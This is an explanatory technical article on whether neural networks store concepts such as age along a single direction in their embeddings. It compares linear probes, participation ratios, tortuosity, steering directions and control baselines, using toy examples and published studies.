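# Whether concepts such as age are stored along a single direction in neural network embeddings

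## What it means to store a concept along a direction

A neural network converts an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and processes that list in a series of steps called layers. (A list taken from a layer inside the network is usually called an activation.) An embedding commonly has several hundred or several thousand entries, none of them labeled. A photograph of an old man might become 512 numbers with no entry for "age". If other software can still work out from those numbers that the man is old, then they contain information about age in some form, but what form is an open question.

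One common answer is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of embeddings. If it holds for age, one direction in that space runs from young to old, and an embedding's position along it gives the person's age. Researchers mean quite different things by the hypothesis, but they like the idea because it would make networks easy to read and to edit with simple arithmetic.

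### Directions, projections and probes

An embedding with three entries is a point in ordinary three-dimensional space, and the geometry works the same way with 512. Suppose a toy network produces these embeddings for photographs of three people:

| Age | Embedding | Projection onto v |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1, 0, 3) | 0.6 |
| 40 | (0, 2, −1) | 1.6 |
| 70 | (3, 1, 2) | 2.6 |

A direction is a vector of length 1, here v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Projecting an embedding onto it means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For the 40-year-old, that gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 1.6. Projection keeps only this one number and discards the rest of the embedding.

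In this example, multiplying the one number by 30 and subtracting 8 gives all three ages exactly. A formula of this kind, with one weight per entry plus a constant, is called a linear probe. Researchers fit the weights to embeddings with known ages while keeping the network frozen. The perfect fit here is not evidence that the embeddings store age, because with three people and three entries, some probe would have fitted any ages. Researchers therefore score probes on inputs that they did not use for fitting.

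Cosine similarity and principal components also come up often. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The 10-year-old and the 70-year-old in the table have a cosine similarity of 0.76, while the 10-year-old and the 40-year-old have −0.42, so cosine similarity can be unrelated to age even when one direction tracks age perfectly. Principal components are the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most. The first captures as much of the variance as any single direction can, and each later one captures as much as possible at right angles to those before it. In the toy example, the first principal component captures about 81% of the variance and lies almost at right angles to v, which captures 13%.

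### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The modern history starts with *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013), which found that in a neural language model's word vectors, pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. For example, "apple" minus "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars". In the most famous example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". On 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, the best vectors gave the right word almost 40% of the time, while guessing would be right well under 1% of the time.

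The word-analogy result is real but weaker than the popular claim. The standard procedure excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed them, the nearest word was the starting word (here "king") in 93% of cases and the word paired with "man" ("woman") in another 5%. For plurals, taking the nearest neighbor of the starting word, with no offset, scored 70%. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concluded that the test mixes up three properties of word vectors, only one of which is a consistent direction for the relation.

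Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave the general hypothesis its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They call a representation linear if each feature of the input has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. They expect networks to represent features this way mainly because a layer mostly multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out in a single step a feature that lies along a direction. In what they call superposition, a network can also represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles and tolerating some interference between features.

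After that the term took off. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers using it in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. (The earliest use they found, from 1976, is in cognitive science and concerns people who picture numbers along an imaginary line, which is oddly close to the question about age.)

With popularity came a sorting-out of meanings. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three readings, which for age would go as follows:

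- **Subspace.** The differences between matched young and old examples all point the same way, like the difference between "king" and "queen".
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read age off the embedding.
- **Intervention.** Adding a suitable vector to the embedding makes the output older and leaves other concepts alone. This is steering.

Park and colleagues prove that the three coincide under a specially chosen geometry at the final layer of a language model. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that without such a choice, they are separate claims about separate objects. Suppose someone doubles the first entry of every embedding and halves the next layer's weights on that entry. The network still computes the same outputs. But the first entry of every young-to-old difference has doubled, while the first weight of an age probe has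 halved, so the cosine similarity between the two can change even though the network's behavior has not. Software stores a probe and a steering vector in the same format, which makes it easy to forget that they are different things.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 definition of "linear", wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He considers the mathematical property more fundamental. Under this newer definition, a concept could spread over a curved surface in several dimensions and still count as linear, so age could have a linear representation without being stored along a single direction.

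In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong version, such as days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. The weak version leaves open whether age is stored along a direction, and the counterexamples to the strong version don't rule it out.

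### Seven claims about age

"Age is stored along a direction" can therefore mean any of the following, roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. **Age is decodable.** Some model, however complicated, can predict age from the embedding.
2. **Age is linearly decodable.** A linear probe is enough.
3. **One line orders all ages.** Projections onto a single direction run from youngest to oldest.
4. **The ages lie on a straight line.** Take the average embedding, or centroid, of the inputs at each age. The centroids line up, and nothing off the line carries information about age.
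5. **The line is variance-aligned.** It runs along the directions in which embeddings vary most.
6. **The line is neuron-aligned.** It runs along one entry of the embedding, so that a single neuron carries age.
7. **The model uses the line.** Moving an embedding along it changes the network's output in the way a change of age should.

The list is only loosely ordered. A single neuron can encode age even if its activation hardly varies, and a network might well rely on a direction that isn't aligned with anything in particular. But most of the evidence people cite for directions comes from linear probes, which test linear decodability, and linear decodability doesn't imply any of the five claims below it on the list.

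Three of them fail in the toy example. A probe recovers the ages perfectly and v puts them in order, but the three points do not lie on a straight line. The step from 10 to 40 is (−1, 2, −4) and the step from 40 to 70 is (3, −1, 3), which point in different directions. Most of the variance is in directions other than v, and no single entry of the embedding increases with age.

Ordering needs a separate argument, because v did order the ages. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) call a direction a rank axis for age if a person who is at least as old as another always has at least as large a projection onto it. This definition is very strict. Two people of the same age would need identical projections, and one swapped pair would disqualify the direction, so in practice they measure how well the order holds on new images. A probe can predict age well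 on average and still put people over sixty in the wrong order.

Probes that sort people into age groups prove even less about order, because they can use a different direction for each group. If five age groups sit at the corners of a regular pentagon, in order around the edge, a straight line can separate each corner from the other four. A linear classifier can therefore get every group right, even though no single direction puts all five in sequence. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same general point, that a concept's values can be linearly separable even if the concept has no consistent direction.

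*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a direct demonstration for straightness and variance, using a simulation in which two hidden numbers generate every input. It compares networks trained to recover those numbers with untrained networks that have random weights. Once the embeddings were about 100 entries long, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from the untrained networks too. This is because, with enough random features, some combination of them will nearly always add up to the target.

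In a network trained with a penalty on large weights, the embeddings lay on a flat plane, and the top two principal components carried 99.57% of the variance. In the untrained network they lay on a saddle, and the top two components carried about 25%. When the network was trained without the penalty, the probe still scored a perfect 1.000, but the hidden numbers accounted for 78% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 99% with the penalty. This was a simulation with two hidden numbers, and real networks may fall anywhere between the two extremes. It does show that you cannot tell from a probe score where a network falls.

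The fifth and sixth claims are easy to confuse because "axis-aligned" can describe either. When Kutluozen and colleagues say their trained network gives an axis-aligned image of the hidden numbers, the axes are principal components. Elsewhere in machine learning, the axes are usually the entries of the embedding, a case Elhage and colleagues call "basis-aligned". Using "variance-aligned" for principal components and "neuron-aligned" for embedding entries avoids the confusion.

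In some parts of a network, it doesn't make sense to ask whether features align with neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you apply any invertible linear transformation to word embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, the model behaves identically, even though the entries of the embeddings are completely different. Individual entries are special only where the architecture treats them separately, for example by applying a nonlinear function to each one. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for entries in that basis. Even there, features often don't align with neurons.

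Even if a linear regression can recover a quantity from a model's embeddings, the model may not use the direction that the regression finds. An informal exchange about token length illustrates this (tokens are the word fragments that language models read). The blog post *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reports that a simple linear regression on a language model's token embeddings cleanly recovers how many characters each token has. A commenter tested whether Pythia-70m, a small language model, uses this direction to break lines in fixed-width text, a task that presumably requires knowing token length. Removing the direction from the model's embeddings had little or no effect on its line breaks. Another participant replied that in a different model the direction had mattered a lot for ending lines after 80 characters. Perhaps Pythia-70m has several directions for length and the commenter removed only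 one.

### Which model, which layer, which data

Lee and colleagues make the more basic complaint that the hypothesis, as people usually state it, can't be proven wrong. The weak version says that some features are linear, so if a feature turns out to be curved, a defender can always reply that it wasn't one of those. They propose that every claim be about one specific model, place in the model where the embedding comes from, feature, and dataset.

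Small changes in how a concept is defined or which dataset is used to test it can reverse the conclusion about whether it is stored along a single direction. For example, Nanda and colleagues in 2023 studied OthelloGPT, a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" on the same boards reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The dataset also matters. Using a set of word vectors named GloVe to complete analogies gave the correct answer to 75% of the questions in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

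The survey also separates the formation of a representation from its use. Formation concerns the path from the input to the embedding. For a given model, layer and dataset D, a feature counts as linearly represented if there are weights W and a constant b such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here y(x) is the true value of the feature for input x, ℓ measures the probe's error, and ε is the largest acceptable average error. For age, the condition might be that the probe's estimates are off by no more than five years on average over a particular collection of photographs. Use concerns the path from the embedding to the output. Testing for it requires an intervention, in which one changes the representation and checks whether the output changes as it would have if the feature had been different.

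This is an improvement, and it forces researchers to say in advance what counts as failure. In terms of the list above, though, formation corresponds to linear decodability, and use corresponds to the seventh claim. The definition doesn't cover order, straightness, variance or neurons. An embedding can pass whether age lies along a straight line or winds through fifty dimensions, as long as a probe predicts age to within five years.

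### Why age is a good test

Much of the classic work on directions uses concepts with two values, such as male and female or English and French. These concepts can't test whether a concept's values fall along a line, because two groups have only two centroids, and any two points lie on a line. Age has many values in a natural order. In the experiments by Sonthalia and colleagues, one of the face datasets, UTKFace, covers ages 21 to 60, which gives up to forty centroids, one per year. Forty points in a space of 512 dimensions could form nearly any shape, so finding them in a line would be evidence that age is stored along a single direction.

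Age is also hard to isolate from other traits, which makes it a more realistic test than most concepts. Older people are more likely to have gray hair, and in text, age correlates with occupation, illness and first names. Park and colleagues warn of this problem for gender: if French text were disproportionately about men, a gender probe could learn to detect French. An age probe could likewise mostly detect gray hair. It would score well on ordinary photographs but fail on a gray-haired thirty-year-old, and a steering vector derived from it would change hair color.

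"Age" also has different meanings in different studies, and each meaning is a different feature in the survey's sense. For a vision model, it is the apparent age of a face. When a language model reads "a 34-year-old nurse", the text states the age, so a probe could be finding a representation of the numeral 34 that has little to do with people. A chatbot has to infer its user's age from vocabulary, topics and passing remarks, and researchers tend to sort the users into a few broad groups. Age is also part of the meaning of words such as "boy" and "man" or "calf" and "cow", where it usually has only two or three levels.

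A direction that works for one of these meanings may not work for another, and even a single meaning leaves open how finely to divide ages and what range to cover. Adience, the second face dataset in the study by Sonthalia and colleagues, labels people with one of eight age groups instead of a year. A direction that perfectly orders the eight groups might still misorder ages within each group, and one that orders adults from 21 to 60 might not place a toddler below them.

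## The measurements and what each can detect

Researchers who look for a concept's direction use several measurements, and an embedding can score well on one and badly on another. Testing the measurements on sets of points with known shapes shows which differences each can detect.

Suppose photographs fall into five age groups, centered on 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 years. Their centroids might sit in any of these arrangements:

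- **Line.** They are evenly spaced from (−1, 0) to (1, 0).
- **Half circle.** They are evenly spaced around a half circle of radius 1, from (−1, 0) over the top at (0, 1) to (1, 0).
- **Perpendicular.** They sit at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, each at right angles to the other four.

In the perpendicular arrangement all the groups are equally far apart, so the 20-year-olds are no closer to the 30-year-olds than to the 60-year-olds. Swapping any two groups leaves the shape unchanged. If a real network represented age this way, it would be odd to say that it stores age along a direction.

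### Counting dimensions

The participation ratio is an effective count of how many dimensions share the variance. Take the covariance matrix of the centroids, which records how each pair of entries varies together, and find its eigenvalues λ, which are the variances along the principal components. Then

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If D of the eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a softer alternative to matrix rank, which increases by one for every additional nonzero eigenvalue, however small.

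The line has one nonzero eigenvalue, so its ratio is 1. On the half circle, the variance is 0.60 horizontally and about 0.17 vertically, which gives a ratio of 1.52. The perpendicular arrangement has four equal eigenvalues, so its ratio is 4. This is the maximum for five centroids, because the calculation first subtracts their average, which removes one dimension. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that without this subtraction, the average vector that all the embeddings share would dominate the result.

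The formula does not include age, so the ratio would still be 1 if the age groups lay on a line in the order 30, 50, 20, 60, 40. A ratio computed from the groups' centroids describes the shape that age makes, while one computed from all the embeddings also reflects lighting, pose and everything else that varies between photographs.

Estimates from real data can be too high or too low. A measured centroid is noisy because it averages a limited number of inputs, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that this noise spreads over all dimensions and raises the ratio. If photographs typically lie 2.5 units from their group's true center in a 512-entry embedding, and each centroid averages 25 of them, each centroid is off by about 0.5 units. In so many dimensions, these errors are nearly perpendicular to the line and to each other. The ratio for a perfectly straight line then comes out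 at about 1.6, slightly above the true value for the half circle. With 400 photographs per group, it comes out at 1.04. *Through the Looking Glass* corrects for the noise by splitting the inputs into two halves and using the covariance between the halves, where independent noise averages out.

Having too few inputs lowers the ratio for a whole dataset. For P inputs and Q recorded neurons, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

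$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

Every neuron in an artificial network can be recorded, so the bias usually comes from having too few inputs. If the true value is 50, an estimate from 100 photographs would be about 33, and an estimate from 1,000 would be about 48. A corrected estimator leaves out the terms that cause this bias, which are those where the same input or neuron appears twice.

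Confusingly, another quantity has the same name. For a single vector v,

$$\mathrm{PR}(v) = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^4}$$

counts how many entries share the vector's weight. For the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) it is 1.85. If you rotate the space until that direction runs along the first entry, it drops to 1, whereas no rotation changes the covariance version. The vector version is therefore a test of whether a direction is neuron-aligned, and it has nothing to do with how many dimensions a concept needs.

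For a random direction in d dimensions, this ratio is about d/3, or roughly 170 when d is 512. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed it for 1,036 concept vectors, such as honesty versus deception, in three families of language models. The median in the middle layers was in the hundreds, so a typical concept vector there is far from aligned with a single neuron.

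### Order and straightness

The axis correlation compares an attribute's values y with the projections p of the embeddings onto a chosen direction. The usual version is Pearson's:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

Spearman's correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the order is right, even if the spacing is uneven. This makes it the fairer test of whether a direction orders a concept's values correctly when the concept may be stored on a compressed scale, for example with ages 20 and 30 further apart than 50 and 60.

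A correlation is calculated along one direction, and its value depends on which direction is chosen. A natural choice is the line from the youngest centroid to the oldest. On the half circle, the projections onto this line bunch up toward the ends but stay in order, so Pearson's correlation is 0.99 and Spearman's is 1. In the perpendicular arrangement, which has no order, the three middle groups all project to the same point. Both correlations are still high, at 0.89, because the two end groups define the direction and so must land at opposite ends of it.

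A fitted direction does even better there. Give the five entries the weights −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the projections put all the groups in order with a correlation of exactly 1. Each group has an entry to itself, so a linear probe can assign it any age. To score a probe, researchers commonly use R², the share of the variance in age that its predictions ŷ account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

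The best linear probe reaches an R² of 1 on the line, 0.98 on the half circle and 1 on the perpendicular arrangement.

Tortuosity measures straightness directly. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, use it to study how language models represent time spans from one day to 500 years. They fit a smooth curve γ through the K centroids μ in order, and divide its length by the straight-line distance between its ends:

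$$\tau = \frac{\int_1^K \lVert \gamma'(t) \rVert \, dt}{\lVert \mu_K - \mu_1 \rVert}$$

A straight path scores 1, and their time spans approach that score in the middle layers but never reach it. If you join the five age centroids with straight segments instead of a smooth curve, the half circle scores 1.53 and the perpendicular arrangement scores 4.

Noise affects tortuosity even more than the participation ratio. The centroid errors of 0.5 units from the earlier example raise the line's tortuosity from 1 to about 1.6. With forty single-year centroids on the same line and the same errors, the tortuosity would be about 13, because each true step would be tiny and nearly all of the measured path would be noise. Tortuosities are therefore not comparable between studies that divide age into different numbers of steps.

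### Cluster separation

Other measures ask how far apart the groups lie compared with the spread inside each one. The silhouette of an embedding is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The Fisher ratio does a similar comparison along one direction w. For two groups whose means differ by Δμ, and whose average within-group covariance is Σ, it is

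$$J(w) = \frac{(w^\top \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

the squared gap between the projected means over the variance inside the groups. A cosine separability ratio divides the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between groups by the average within groups, so that 1 means no separation.

The table shows the results for the five age groups. For the silhouette, each group has just enough noise to place its members 0.05 units apart on average.

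| Measure | Line | Half circle | Perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of centroids | 1 | 1.52 | 4 |
| Tortuosity, straight segments | 1 | 1.53 | 4 |
| Pearson, youngest-to-oldest line | 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Spearman, same line | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| R² of the best linear probe | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Silhouette | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The perpendicular arrangement, which has no order, decodes perfectly and has the best-separated groups. Judged only by a probe score and a silhouette, it would rate at least as highly as the line, and the half circle, where age is ordered, would rate worst of the three for decoding. The participation ratio clearly distinguishes the perpendicular arrangement (tortuosity does too, but few studies report it). However, the participation ratio would be 1 for a line even if the ages along it were jumbled, so showing that age lies along a line takes both a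 dimension count and an axis correlation.

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) analyzed word categories in language models such as BERT with a theory of how many groups a linear classifier can separate. Separation gets easier when groups are small, have few dimensions, and have uncorrelated centroids. Centroids on a line are maximally correlated, which makes the groups harder to separate.

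The only numerical concept in that study was a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, categories such as parts of speech became more separable from layer to layer, while depth generally became less separable. The paper suggests that measures based on classification may miss how a network represents such a quantity. They could easily miss how it represents age, too.

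### Reading a concept and writing it

Even when a concept does have a direction, the best direction for reading it can differ from the direction along which it is written into the embedding. Suppose an embedding has two entries. Age changes only the first, and the brightness of the photograph changes both equally:

$$x = \text{age} \cdot (1, 0) + \text{brightness} \cdot (1, 1)$$

If brightness has four times the variance of age, the first entry's correlation with age is only 0.45. But the second entry contains only brightness, so subtracting it from the first leaves exactly the age. The best readout is therefore (1, −1), which is at 45 degrees to the direction that age moves the embedding. Its two weights are equal in size, although only the first entry varies with age.

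*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) gives this example without the faces. It calls the readout weights the filter, the direction (1, 0) the pattern, and the unwanted variation the distractor. The filter has to be at right angles to the distractor, so if the distractor's direction changes, the filter turns with it even though nothing about age has changed.

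Brain researchers had run into the problem earlier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine a surgeon who removes the wrong tissue after using a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. In one of their simulations, two conditions differ in the first measurement channel but not the second, yet the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

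They also convert the filter into the pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the data. In the two-entry example, this turns (1, −1) back into (1, 0). For two groups, the pattern is the difference between their means. For a graded concept such as age, it is the covariance of each entry with age.

Adding (1, 0) to the embedding makes the face one unit older without changing its brightness. Moving along the readout direction until the readout rises by one unit means adding (0.5, −0.5), which makes the face one unit older but also half a unit darker. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, therefore look for both an encoding direction and a decoding direction for each concept in a vision network.

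The two directions differ more for some concepts than for others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression weights with mean differences in two language models. For compassion, the average cosine similarity was 0.98 or 0.99. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples were harder to separate.

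Part of the variation comes from how researchers fit the probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, join the two extremes with the formula

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where λ sets how strongly to penalize large weights and I is the identity matrix. With λ near zero and enough data, this is the direction with the highest Fisher ratio. As λ grows it turns into the mean difference. In the brightness example it moves from (1, −1) through (2, −1), when λ equals the variance of the brightness, to (1, 0).

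Sadeghi and Becker tested this family of directions on truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They measured reading by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. The AUROC was 0.96–0.98 for the best readout and 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. The direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best readout changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did, at equal disturbance to unrelated text. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

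So two studies can report different "age directions" from the same embeddings and both be right. The two-entry example has age on a single straight line and still produces a cosine of 0.7 between the regression direction and the mean difference, so such a cosine isn't evidence that age needs two dimensions. Regression directions are also less stable than mean differences. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that in vision models, classifier weights depend on the strength of the penalty on large weights and even on the random seed, especially when data are scarce.

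### Controls

Scoring a probe on photographs that weren't used to fit it doesn't reveal the perpendicular arrangement, because a new photograph of a 40-year-old lies near a centroid already represented in the fitting data.

Holding out a whole age group does reveal it. A probe fitted to the groups from 20 to 50, using the smallest weights that give the best fit, predicts 60 for the 60-year-olds if the groups lie on the line. On the half circle it predicts about 50, because the curve has bent away from the direction that worked for younger people. In the perpendicular arrangement it predicts 35, the average age in its training data. This test takes almost no compute and checks for the right property, because a direction for age should also work for ages that were not used to find it.

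Held-out data can contain the same superficial cues as the training data. Scherbakov and colleagues made their vectors from invented stories that express a concept or its opposite. Vectors built without one language or genre still classified stories from the omitted group with a median AUROC of at least 0.997. But word frequencies alone, without a language model, separated the stories with a median AUROC of 0.986, so the vectors might have captured vocabulary. To check, they replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten concepts and recomputed the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.94–0.98 with the originals, and the lowest was 0.78. A study of age in text needs a similar check.

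Another control repeats the analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a brain scan appeared to show a dead salmon responding to pictures of people in social situations. The paper notes that probing and several other methods also produce plausible-looking findings on untrained networks, so the useful number is the difference between the trained network's result and the random one's. This difference may be small for probe scores and larger for measures based on variance, such as reverse predictivity and spectral concentration, as in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, who propose both measures.

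A third baseline comes from shuffling the labels, which can be done in two ways. The first gives each photograph the age of another chosen at random. This removes any connection between embedding and age, so a sound method should score at chance on held-out data. The second gives each age group a random age, so that all the 20-year-olds might be labelled 50. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this with words, assigning each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on these random ones. In one comparison, part-of-speech tagging from a layer of the language model ELMo was about as accurate as tagging from a random baseline, but had much higher selectivity.

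Researchers disagree about what selectivity means. The original idea was that only the probe can learn random labels, so the control measures the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on control tasks dropped substantially with a random model, so the result also depends on the embeddings. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task can be trivial, because the best strategy is to memorize each word's label and guess the most common label for new words.

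For age, it is useful that the control score depends on the embeddings. Averaged over every way of reassigning the five ages, the best linear probe has an R² of 0.25 on the line, 0.50 on the half circle and 1 in the perpendicular arrangement. Subtracting these from the real scores gives 0.75, 0.48 and 0. All three arrangements use the same kind of probe, so the differences come from the embeddings. The 0 is correct for the perpendicular arrangement, because a linear probe fits every order of the ages equally well there.

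Comparisons between directions need a baseline too. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 0.044 for 512 dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 between age directions from two datasets would be well above chance, although the directions would still be 78 degrees apart.

The 1/√d baseline is often too low, because real embeddings don't use all dimensions equally. For random vectors with the same covariance as the embeddings, the typical cosine is about 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio, so a ratio of 25 gives 0.2. In Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors for Qwen3-8B, the median cosine between the vector for warmth and those for the other 1,035 concepts was 0.163, while 1/√d is 0.016 for the model's 4,096-entry activations.

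To interpret the upper end of the scale, we also need to know how similar a direction is to itself when recomputed from new data. With 8 stories for each side of a concept, the vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues already classified new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81–0.93, but two vectors for the same concept from separate sets of stories had a cosine of only 0.39–0.47. The cosine was 0.91–0.93 with 128 stories and above 0.99 with 500. A low cosine between the age directions from two small studies might therefore reflect only sampling noise.

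### Three pairs of concepts

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, applied several of these measurements to text. They ran 100 sentences for each concept through two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, and averaged each model's final-layer activations over each sentence. They compared computer science with Shakespeare, information security with the theory of computation, and hateful with non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election.

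Besides the cosine separability ratio, they compared the shapes of the groups. Two groups can have the same centroid while one is more spread out or stretched in another direction. After reducing the activations to 50 principal components, they computed

$$\tilde F = \frac{\lVert \Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 \rVert_F}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \Sigma_1 \rVert_F + \lVert \Sigma_2 \rVert_F\right)}$$

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the two groups' covariance matrices and the double bars are the square root of the sum of squared entries. Identical shapes give 0. To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the labels of the sentences 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one. Each cell gives GPT-OSS-20B first and BERT-large second.

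| Pair | Cosine ratio | Covariance difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, Shakespeare | 1.406 / 1.487 | 1.238 / 1.267 | < 0.001 / < 0.001 |
| Security, theory of computation | 1.358 / 1.505 | 1.268 / 1.195 | < 0.001 / < 0.001 |
| Hateful, non-hateful tweets | 1.012 / 1.012 | 0.416 / 0.492 | 0.025 / 0.130 |

The shuffles are essential because large covariance differences can arise by chance. With 100 sentences per group, random relabeling produces a difference as large as the measured 0.492 13% of the time. Adding a prompt before each tweet that asked the models to classify it as hateful or not didn't reveal a difference either.

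Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation broadly increases with how distinct two concepts are to people. The hate-speech result fits this, but the other two pairs hardly differ, and in BERT the two branches of computer science are slightly further apart than computer science and Shakespeare. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the tweets all come from one collection, which the researchers chose to keep style and topic constant, while the academic pairs differ in subject matter and vocabulary.

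The models could represent hatefulness along a single direction and still have a cosine ratio near 1, because the ratio averages over every dimension. Suppose two groups have equal random spread in all 1,024 dimensions of BERT-large's activations, and their means differ by four standard deviations along one of them. A probe on that direction would classify about 98% of examples correctly, yet the cosine ratio would be only about 1.008, lower than the 1.012 for the tweets. Ponde and colleagues accept that classification may still be possible when separation is poor. Similarly, a direction could track age almost perfectly in faces even if old and young faces looked thoroughly mixed by any measure of average distance.

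## Theoretical reasons to expect a line or a curve

Nobody programs a network to place ages along a line, so if it does, the cause must lie in its architecture, training or data. Theorists have proposed explanations of all three kinds, some of which predict a curve instead.

### Linear decoding is cheap

In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, linear probes worked on untrained networks. This follows from a general result about random features, which are the outputs of a network with random weights. For any quantity that varies smoothly with the input and any error tolerance, a wide enough network (one whose embeddings have enough entries) almost certainly has a linear probe that predicts the quantity to within that tolerance.

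The proof uses a kernel κ(x, x′), which is a similarity score for two inputs. As a random network f gets wider, the product f(x)·f(x′) of two embeddings settles down to such a score. A quantity z counts as smooth if you can build it, as closely as you like, by adding up weighted similarities to some reference inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. Then

$$z(x) \approx \sum_i a_i\,\kappa(x_i, x) \approx \Big(\sum_i a_i f(x_i)\Big)\cdot f(x)$$

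The expression in brackets is a fixed list of weights, so it is a linear probe. For age, the probe would in effect compare a new face with many reference faces.

A smaller example shows how curved features can add up to a nearly straight readout. Both sin z and sin 2z are curved, but (4/3) sin z − (1/6) sin 2z stays within 0.03 of z everywhere between −1 and 1. A probe that combines hundreds of random features has far more coefficients to adjust.

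So a probe should be able to get age out of almost any sufficiently wide network, trained or not, whatever shape the ages make.

The result also doesn't specify how wide the network must be. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the required width can be astronomical even when the target is a single ReLU neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. For some such neurons, random features fail unless their number, or the size of the probe's weights, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

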